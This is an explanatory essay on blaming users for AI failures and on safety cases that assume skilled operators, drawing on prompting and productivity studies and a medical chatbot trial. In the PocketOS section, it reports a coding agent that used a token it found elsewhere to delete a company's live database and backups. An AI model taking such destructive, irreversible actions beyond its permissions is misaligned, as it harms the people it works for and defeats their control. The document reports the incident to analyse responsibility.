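# Blaming users for AI failures, and safety cases that assume skilled users

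## The argument that the user lacked skill, and the place of operators in a safety case

When an AI product gives a wrong answer or does damage, its developer or admirers often blame the user for wording the request badly, setting the tool up wrongly or breaking the terms of use. This reply, the user-skill defense, is sometimes correct, because AI products do reward practice and users do cause some failures. But it also leaves the customer, rather than the company, to bear the losses and prevent the next failure, so it matters whether the defense is true in a particular case.

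The question of user skill also comes up before anything has gone wrong, when a company makes a safety case, its argument that the system is safe. The company often relies on the operator, the person using the system, to notice a mistake and stop it. But it may also sell the product to people with no training. If those people can't do what the company assumed they would do, the safety case was wrong from the start, regardless of who is blamed later.

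Programmers often make this defense with the phrase "skill issue", a video game taunt for players who blame the game when they lose. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, a podcast episode from March 2026, the host Sarah Guo asked Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, what limited his work now. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that he had typed hardly a line of code since December. He left most of it to agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files as well as write text. Karpathy answered that even when the agents fail, it mostly feels like a skill issue. He said the capability is there, and "you just haven't found a way to string together what's available". The instructions file might have been poor, he suggested, or the agent might have needed a better memory tool. Guo found this empowering,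 since a person can always get better.

Karpathy was talking about himself, and he hedged. He had said much the same in a December 2025 post, which *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reproduces, writing that he could be ten times more powerful and that failing to get there "feels decidedly like skill issue". In the podcast he also admitted that he had not given his household agent access to his email and calendar because he was still a little suspicious of it. Calling something a "skill issue" is harmless as self-criticism, but it becomes a defense of the product when someone says it to another person whose tool has just failed.

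In *That's a Skill Issue*, Jim Nielsen observes that AI's proponents tell a disappointed user "skill issue", whereas people who design for users watch someone go wrong and say "skill issue on us, the people who made this". When Nielsen struggled with a programming tool called Web Origami, he kept apologizing for his difficulties, but its maker, Jan Miksovsky, wondered whether the tool failed to match what a user would expect. Nielsen objects that blaming the user treats the technology as fixed and expects people to adapt to it. His example doesn't settle who is responsible for what, because a designer can habitually treat every confusion as a fault in the design and still think that some users are careless.

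### Three forms of the defense

People use the defense to make at least three different claims, and the evidence for one of them does little for the others.

"It works if you prompt it well" implies that a better user would get a better result from the same model. Researchers can test this by experiment, but only if someone says beforehand what prompting well consists of. Otherwise, every success can be credited to the model and every failure blamed on the prompt, so no result could count against the product. A remark from X, reproduced with Marcus's *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, compares this to telling people whose prayers fail that they didn't pray well enough. Good prompting also can't rule out every failure. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* lists missteps by coding agents that a programmer has to catch, and warns that they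 have a real chance of happening "regardless of the rigor in prompting".

"This was user error" is a claim about an incident. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, set the coding agent Cursor to work on a routine task. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at Cursor and at Railway, the cloud company that held the data. Boran (2026) reports in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS’s database, not the AI* that the most popular reply called the post a scathing indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault".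 *AI didn't delete your database, you did* also blamed the user, arguing that you can't blame a tool for your own mistakes.

Both companies and bystanders make this claim. Fortune (2026) reported that after a run of outages at Amazon in March 2026, the company said only one of them involved AI. Amazon said the cause of that outage was an "engineering team user error", but it also blamed its own systems for giving the error a "broader impact than it should have".

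Safety engineers try to separate a user's part in a failure from the question of blame, so they prefer the term "use error" to "user error". A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to an unintended result. Crane's handling of the token can be called a use error because it was part of the chain of events, whether Crane, Cursor or Railway should be held responsible. People who call it "user error" tend to blame the user before anyone has investigated.

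"This was misuse" is a claim, based on law and usage policies, that the user broke a written rule, such as one in the company's terms of use or instructions. The user may have been skilled and still have broken it. OpenAI made this claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. But the existence of a rule is weak evidence that users knew of it, and the maker may well have been able to predict that many of them would break it, which lawyers call foreseeable misuse.

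### What a safety case assumes about the operator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The last part of that definition matters: an argument that covers trained engineers on a test server doesn't cover a shopkeeper with a live customer database. A very small safety case for a coding agent might go like this:

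1. In tests, the agent proposed a command that would destroy data in one task out of 1,000.
2. Before any such command runs, the software shows it to the operator and asks for approval.
3. The operator recognizes a destructive command and refuses it.
4. Therefore the agent is safe enough for use on a company's live systems.

Line 3 is an operator assumption, a step that holds only if the operator notices, understands and responds as expected. Everything rests on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 tasks a month. The agent will then propose about ten destructive commands. If the operator catches a share *c* of them, the expected number of losses each month is

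10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − *c*).

With an operator who catches 99% of these deletions, the company loses data about once every ten months. At 90%, it loses data about once a month. An operator who has got used to clicking "approve" and catches only half will let five deletions through each month. The software is the same in all these cases, and lines 1 and 2 are still true, but the conclusion in line 4 goes from arguable to absurd as the operator catches fewer deletions.

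If line 3 is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the agent may still be safe. For example, the cloud provider might keep deleted data for a week, so that anyone can undo the damage. But then the company has to add that to the argument and show that it works.

Line 3 also needs a different kind of evidence. The company can check the first two lines by testing its software, but to check the third it has to test people who resemble the product's future users. A trial with the company's own engineers gives a value of *c* for engineers. If the sales department then offers the agent to everybody, nobody knows the value of *c* for the people who will actually use it.

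When a company that relied on the user to prevent an accident blames "user error", it is reporting that line 3 failed. If its safety case allowed for one miss in a hundred, a single miss is unsurprising and the case may still hold. If the misses continue, they are evidence against the safety case, and retraining or scolding the latest operator will not fix the case.

### Four questions for sorting the cases

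Since the defense is sometimes right, we need a way to tell when. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Would a competent user have avoided the failure?
2. Was the product offered to the kind of user who failed?
3. Could that user have known what was needed?
4. Who could have prevented the failure most easily?

Asking what a competent user would have done helps to show whether the trouble lies in the person or in the situation. The psychologist James Reason drew that distinction for medicine in *Human error* (2000). He describes a "person approach", which traces accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness and responds with posters, new procedures, retraining and shaming. His "system approach" assumes that people will err even in the best organizations, and asks how and why the defenses failed. Those defenses are like slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when their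 holes line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of the person on the spot. Others are latent conditions, such as a misleading alarm or an unworkable procedure, which designers and managers created, perhaps years earlier. Latent conditions have the practical advantage that people can find and fix them before an accident.

Reason's main evidence against blaming individuals is that mishaps fall into patterns. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, often the best people. He also cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless, though that figure describes trained mechanics and can't be assumed to hold for chatbot users. Reason still accepts that some acts are egregious. He says the operators at Chernobyl wrongly switched off one safety system after another, and he wants organizations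 to agree on where blameless conduct ends. But he warns against stopping at individual blame, which he notes is emotionally satisfying and suits managers and lawyers.

A safety case states the product's use and setting, so it raises the question of whether the company offered the product to this kind of user. Even if a competent user might have avoided the failure, the company might have been unreasonable to expect competence from the people it was selling to.

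Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, bases her account of misplaced blame on what the user could have known. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away, and the reactor shut itself down, as it should have. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days before, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

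A front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish calls the operators' position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to a failure in a complicated automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they decided wrongly because they had wrong information. Elish ties the concept to people with limited control over the system, which an investigator can check, so being blamed is not enough to make someone a crumple zone.

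The question of who could most easily have prevented an accident comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that, for efficiency, the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Under the older idea of negligence, a court decides whether someone should have taken a precaution by asking, roughly, whether it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, explains that Calabresi's test spares the judge this calculation. The judge only has to identify the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The paper gives the example of a schoolgirl who fell against the glass wall of a gym during a lesson. A Venice court held the school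 authorities liable in 2003. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, and did so after the accident, while the girl could only have avoided the risk by skipping the class.

Calabresi's test determines who should pay, not who behaved badly. Sometimes that can be the user, for instance when the user can check a machine's answer in a minute and the maker has no way to check it. Calabresi and Melamed also say that efficiency is only one consideration, alongside the distribution of wealth and other concerns of justice.

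The answers to these questions are mixed in the PocketOS case. A competent administrator would probably not have left a token with "blanket authority" where an agent could find it, and would have kept a copy of the data somewhere else. Crane had made the token for another purpose and, by his own account, never understood how much it permitted. But coding agents attract small companies like his that build software quickly. Railway also stored the backups in the same volume as the data, which Boran counts as a significant failure, though she puts most of the blame on Crane. Crane could easily have narrowed the token's permissions, but Railway could have protected all its customers from the same mistake by holding deleted volumes for a few days. Crane therefore deserves some of the blame, but far less than 100% of it.

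### Licensed pilots and open text boxes

Any fair account of AI failures has to allow for the user-skill defense in its strongest form. Many of the most useful tools are dangerous or useless in untrained hands. A scalpel too blunt to hurt a patient would be no good to a surgeon, and most people would crash an aircraft if they tried to fly one. We keep these tools and train, examine and license the people who use them. Similarly, an agent that can repair a database has to be able to alter it, and a version so cautious that no beginner could do harm with it would be a worse tool for an expert. Holding users responsible also helps, because people who expect the vendor to answer for everything have less reason to check what the machine has done.

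A pilot's license certifies skill, but it also keeps unlicensed people from flying. A company that compares its product to an aircraft and then sells it to anyone ignores that restriction. Spinellis (2026), in *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon*, mocks the promise that non-programmers can build serious software as "true in the same way that non-pilots can land a plane", provided you redefine "land". The comparison works for AI products that companies restrict to trained people, but when companies don't restrict them, it counts against the defense that the user lacked skill.

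Shops sell kitchen knives without asking for a license, as a defender of AI products could fairly point out, but a buyer can see what a knife does. A chatbot writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and an agent's access to a company's backups may be invisible until the agent uses it.

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist who works on AI and interface design, thinks the prompt itself is the problem. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, her essay in Communications of the ACM, argues that prompting began as a way for machine-learning engineers to test and debug their models, then became the standard interface for the public, though no one had designed it for them. Prompts look like ordinary language but work differently. People in conversation ask each other what they mean and read each other's tone, whereas a model's output can change a great deal with a synonym, space or comma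 that no human listener would care about, and the same prompt may give another result tomorrow. As evidence that prompting is difficult, Morris cites professional prompt engineers, a website that sells prompts, and systems such as Dall-E 3 and Gemini that sometimes rewrite what the user typed. She would prefer menus and templates that show beginners what a system can do, and systems that ask about the user's intentions.

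Morris also finds fault with experts' prompting. A researcher may try a hundred prompts, find one that works and publish only that one. She calls this "prompt-hacking", and researchers can do it without meaning to deceive. It weakens the claim that a model works if you prompt it well, because one success after many unreported failures is poor evidence of what even a skilled user will get on the first attempt.

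Some of this is probably out of date. Morris took her examples of sensitivity to wording from models of 2024 and earlier, and the skills on Karpathy's list mostly concern setting up agents, their memory and their permissions, with wording only a small part. Her objection to the empty text box has held up better, because the box still doesn't show a newcomer what the system does badly or what it can access. Karpathy said in the No Priors interview that few people would build a home system like his today, and he expected the need for such skill to disappear within "a year or two or three" as the software improved. If he is right, users need much of this skill now only because developers haven't yet built software that makes it unnecessary.

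## How much prompting skill changes results: two experiments

Two experiments come closest to testing the claim that an AI product works if you prompt it well. In one, people who adjusted their prompts to a better image generator improved their results about twice as much as the better software alone would have. In the other, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and practice with the main tool made little visible difference.

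### Half the gain from a better image generator

The best evidence for the user-skill defense comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). In December 2023 the researchers recruited 2,059 people online and asked each to reproduce a picture by describing it to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. DALL-E did not retain earlier prompts, so each one had to describe the whole picture. Participants earned $4, and the best-performing fifth got another $8. The researchers dropped people who wrote too few prompts, kept repeating one or skipped the final survey, which left 1,893 participants.

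Each person used one of three randomly assigned versions of the software, without being told which. Some used the older DALL-E 2 and some used the newer DALL-E 3. The rest used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote the prompt before the image generator received it.

The researchers scored each image's similarity to the target with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The same prompt can produce different images, so they generated ten images from each prompt and averaged the scores. People with DALL-E 3 (without the rewriting) came 0.0164 points closer to the target, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting over.

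That gain mixes two things, the better model and the better prompts. Jahani and colleagues separated them by replaying the prompts: they took what each group had written and ran it on the other group's model as well. If *Q*(model, prompts) is the average score, then

gain = [*Q*(new, old) − *Q*(old, old)] + [*Q*(new, new) − *Q*(new, old)].

The first bracket changes the model and keeps the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 2. The second keeps the new model and changes the prompts. The results, measured from the score of the old prompts on the old model, were:

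| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The model alone accounted for 51% of the gain, and the change in prompts accounted for nearly all the rest. This split is imprecise because the prompting effect's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The new prompts may have accounted for anywhere from less than a tenth of the gain to most of it.

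Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than the old prompts, within the margin of error (lower left cell of the table). Extra detail helped only when the model could act on it, so a better prompt would not have helped someone whose model lacked that ability.

Jahani and colleagues also asked who benefits, using a simple mathematical model in which output quality is 1 − e^(−θ*sx*), where θ is the AI model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort put into the prompt. Each unit of effort subtracts *k* from the user's net benefit, so a user who weighs quality against effort will stop at a quality of 1 − *k*/(θ*s*). If *k* is 0.05 and the AI model's capacity is 0.5, a user of skill 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.8 and a user of skill 1 reaches 0.9. If capacity doubles, they reach 0.9 and 0.95, so the gap between them halves. As predicted, weaker performers in the data gained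 more from the upgrade. The researchers had also expected skilled users to gain more from adapting their prompts, but found no sign of this.

When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, they still beat the DALL-E 2 group, but the rewriting erased 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 otherwise gave. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed what the user meant, which is harmful when the aim is to copy a particular picture. *Study*, MIT Sloan's own summary of the experiment, reports this as a 58% fall in performance, a much larger effect than the researchers found. In that summary David Holtz, one of the researchers, says the result shows what can happen "when designers make assumptions about how people will use" AI systems. A user in this group could have written a good prompt and received a worse picture because of a step they couldn't see.

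This experiment supports the view that users' behavior matters, but it gives less support for blaming a particular user. The participants were not expert prompters, and they adapted by trial and error within a single session. Holtz says the best of them were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. If ordinary people can learn the skill in 25 minutes, their lack of it is a weak excuse for a product that fails them, unless they never got the chance to practice.

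They also had a great advantage over most users of AI, because the target picture was on the screen and they could see what was wrong with each attempt and correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar point of law has no right answer to compare the reply with, so they can't improve the prompt by trial and error. Jahani limits the finding to tasks with a clear measure of success and a ceiling on how good the result can be.

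### Programmers who expected to be faster

Programmers can usually tell whether their code works, so they should be well placed to learn what AI tools do well. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

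The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Crane's company later used the same editor.

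The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 76 with it. In the trial, AI increased the time by 19%, to 119 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

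The developers were competent professionals judging their own daily work, yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. So when a satisfied expert defends a product by saying "it works for me", that is poor evidence of what skill adds. But the developers may have valued something other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

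Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to overuse it. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and did it himself.

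AI slowed the developers more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced. "Skill" here covers both skill at the job and skill with the tool, and the AI had less to add when developers were more skilled at the job.

### The reply that they were new to the tool

One objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, pointed out that 56% of them had never used it. He suspected that AI tools have "a much steeper learning curve than most people expect" and that the developers in the trial were still early in it. He noted that one of the developers who gained most from AI also had the most Cursor experience.

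The data on experience give this theory little support. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result. When Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by the developer's total hours with Cursor, they saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

METR at first had only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. This was the best evidence for the learning curve. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks lowers the estimated speedup for the most experienced group from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Two people are far too few to show that long practice is useless.

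Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience can't by itself explain why this trial came out differently. More than 90% of the developers had already prompted language models, and reviewers had considered prompting the main skill before they saw the result. METR had also given the developers basic training in Cursor. Rush added that very experienced users might have become worse at programming without AI, which would make their speedup larger even if the tool helped them no more than anyone else. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and said that the trial "doesn't really speak to this".

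Willison agreed that it was a mistake to settle on one explanation, but he still settled on the developers' deep knowledge of their projects. That seems better supported than the learning curve, though 16 people are too few to make either explanation very secure. An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase.

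### What METR found next

The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported in February that it could no longer get a reliable answer. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

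The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because it would forbid AI on half their tasks. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. It also struggled to measure how long tasks took when developers did other work while their agents ran.

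The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks its figures understate the benefit. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's overall estimate was a 6% speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside attempt to explain this figure, gives speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate is 20%, but its author chose values that favor high speedups, to see how much the missing people and tasks might matter.

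Later work mostly shows gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI at different times, and found that both coding assistants and agents raised productivity in writing code. Less of that gain reached the finished software, because with agents the reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. So some of the skill needed to use AI has to come from reviewers who didn't write the prompt.

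In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. This fits the user-skill view, but people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to keep using it. The gains are also self-reported, and METR's own staff, who know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

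### Whether newer models need less skill

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer from the first trial said that models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 could already do far more with less guidance than earlier models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot published in November, gives a more recent measure of what a better model adds. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Like the raw difference between the DALL-E groups, this figure includes the effect of anything people did to adapt to the better model, so it doesn't measure how much less skill they needed with that model.

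Research on prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's answers to change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, is more directly relevant. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 openly available models on multiple-choice questions, making trivial changes such as turning "Answers" into "ANSWERS". They measured how much each change altered the influence of particular words and combinations of words on the model's answer. Larger models were less sensitive, as were models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Including a few worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. But even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of the strongest influences on it had changed.

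The user-skill defense applies poorly to these failures. Nobody could reasonably know that capital letters would turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a user who gets a wrong answer because of them hasn't shown a lack of competence.

A careful user can't always detect the problem either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the top 20 genes from the same experimental data. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning led some models to choose almost entirely different genes, though each prompt gave very stable answers when the researchers repeated it. A scientist who checked one of these prompts by running it five times would have seen the same list each time, and might well have trusted it.

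Other differences between prompts do reflect what the user knows. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 variations and reports that the best-performing prompts also gave the most consistent results, and that they tended to contain technical terms from the field and explicit instructions. A specialist supplies these without thinking, but a patient may not know which symptoms to mention, let alone what doctors call them. The researchers also built an agent that rewrites prompts along these lines, and it cut the variation in coding results by up to 40.7%. Although automatic rewriting spoiled the DALL-E pictures, it can evidently help when it makes a request more precise.

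There is less direct evidence about requests that leave things out. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, distinguishes sensitivity to wording from "specification fragility", the risk that a model goes wrong when the task is incomplete, implicit or slightly ambiguous. Users of GPT-3 often had to choose and order examples carefully. The review concludes that later models need less of this but can still react to the phrasing, the requested format or the tools available. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still treats sensitivity as an unsolved problem, though its most striking figure, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama 2, released in 2023.

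Meanwhile, people seem to be spelling out less in their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later requests were more indirect, implicit and fragmentary. Perhaps users have learned that newer models can fill in the gaps. The study didn't measure the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show whether the models filled in those gaps correctly.

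On this evidence, users of newer models probably don't need to word their prompts as carefully, but they still need to know what they want and include the details the model can't infer.

### From an average to a single failure

The first of the four questions is whether a competent user would have avoided the failure. Knowing that skill helps on average doesn't answer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 10 of 100 tasks when beginners write the prompts, and on 6 of the same 100 when experts do. Skill then prevents 40% of the failures. But if the experts fail only on tasks where the beginners also failed, it would be wrong to blame lack of skill for six of the beginners' ten failures.

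In general, under the same assumption, if beginners fail at rate *b* and experts at rate *e*, skill would have prevented a share (*b* − *e*)/*b* of the beginners' failures. If the experts had failed on only 1 task in 100, the share would be 90% and the defense would usually be correct. Neither experiment gives these rates. Jahani and colleagues measured how closely pictures matched, and METR's trials measured time.

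The replay method could supply them, though. After a disputed failure, an investigator could ask several competent users to write their own prompts for the same task, without telling them what went wrong, and then run each prompt many times on the same version of the model. The first user's prompt is a good explanation of the failure if nearly all of those runs succeed, but not if a third of them fail in the same way.

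## The Oxford trial of medical chatbots with the public

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often don't know which symptoms matter, so they can't tell whether they have written a good prompt. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial, led from the University of Oxford, that shows how serious this problem can be. They compared how well three language models did alone with how well members of the public did using the same models.

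Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of the kind people face at home, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best disposition, or course of action for the patient. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

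Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants imagined they were the patient in up to two scenarios, chose what level of care to seek and named the conditions behind that choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

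| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report by heise. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition (the level of care to seek) in 56.3%. People using the models were significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions. The groups didn't differ significantly on disposition, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

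Chatbot users did worse than the other participants at naming the illness and about as well at choosing care, though a product sold as a help ought to improve people's choices. On their project's web page, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true of naming the illness but goes too far for the choice of care.

Suppose an ideal user would type in the whole scenario and copy down the model's answer. The share of failures that skill prevents, (*b* − *e*)/*b*, then differs greatly between the two tasks. People failed to name a relevant condition at least 65.5% of the time and the ideal user would fail 5.1% of the time, so skill would have prevented about 92% of those failures. For disposition, or which service to go to, the failure rates are about 57% and 43.7%, so skill would have prevented only about 23%.

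The 92% figure probably makes the argument that users lack skill look stronger than it is. A model that lists many conditions has more chances of a match than participants, who named 1.33 on average. Patients at home also don't have a case history written by three doctors to paste into the chatbot.

### Where the information was lost

Information was lost both in what users told the models and in what they took from the replies. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with users, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with 91% to 99% when the models had the full text of the scenario. Users then left many of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

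Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

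The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in the British study call a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

In one example, two people had the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care. Only the person sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor knows that a sudden start is a warning sign of a bleed and would ask about it. But even without that detail, the advice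 to lie down was dangerous, because the symptoms both people reported can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

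This second loss limits what better prompting could achieve. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of users' final answers included one, so users carried over about half at best. If users had described their symptoms perfectly, the models might have mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, as they did when tested without users. But if users had still carried over only half, about 48% of their final answers would have been correct, roughly level with the control group's 47%. To do better than they would have with a search engine, users would also have needed answers that were easier to use.

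Some of the users' habits did make things worse. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model could reply. Another user noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right conclusion. People could learn to ask more open questions and to catch such misreadings. But knowing which symptom separates a migraine from a brain bleed is part of what the patient came to the chatbot for. So for many of these failures, the answer to the third of the four questions, whether the user could have known what was needed, is fairly clearly no.

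### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often support medical claims with scores on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the same three models on 236 of its questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. But their scores on a topic were a poor guide to how well people did when using them on that topic. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

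An exam question doesn't test most of what went wrong in the trial, because no user has to describe symptoms or decide whether to believe the reply. Whoever wrote the question has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in medical language, and the model only has to pick from a short list of answers.

Simulated patients, in which one language model plays the patient and another gives the advice, are supposed to fill that gap cheaply. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations with GPT-4o playing every patient, instructed to use lay language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants.

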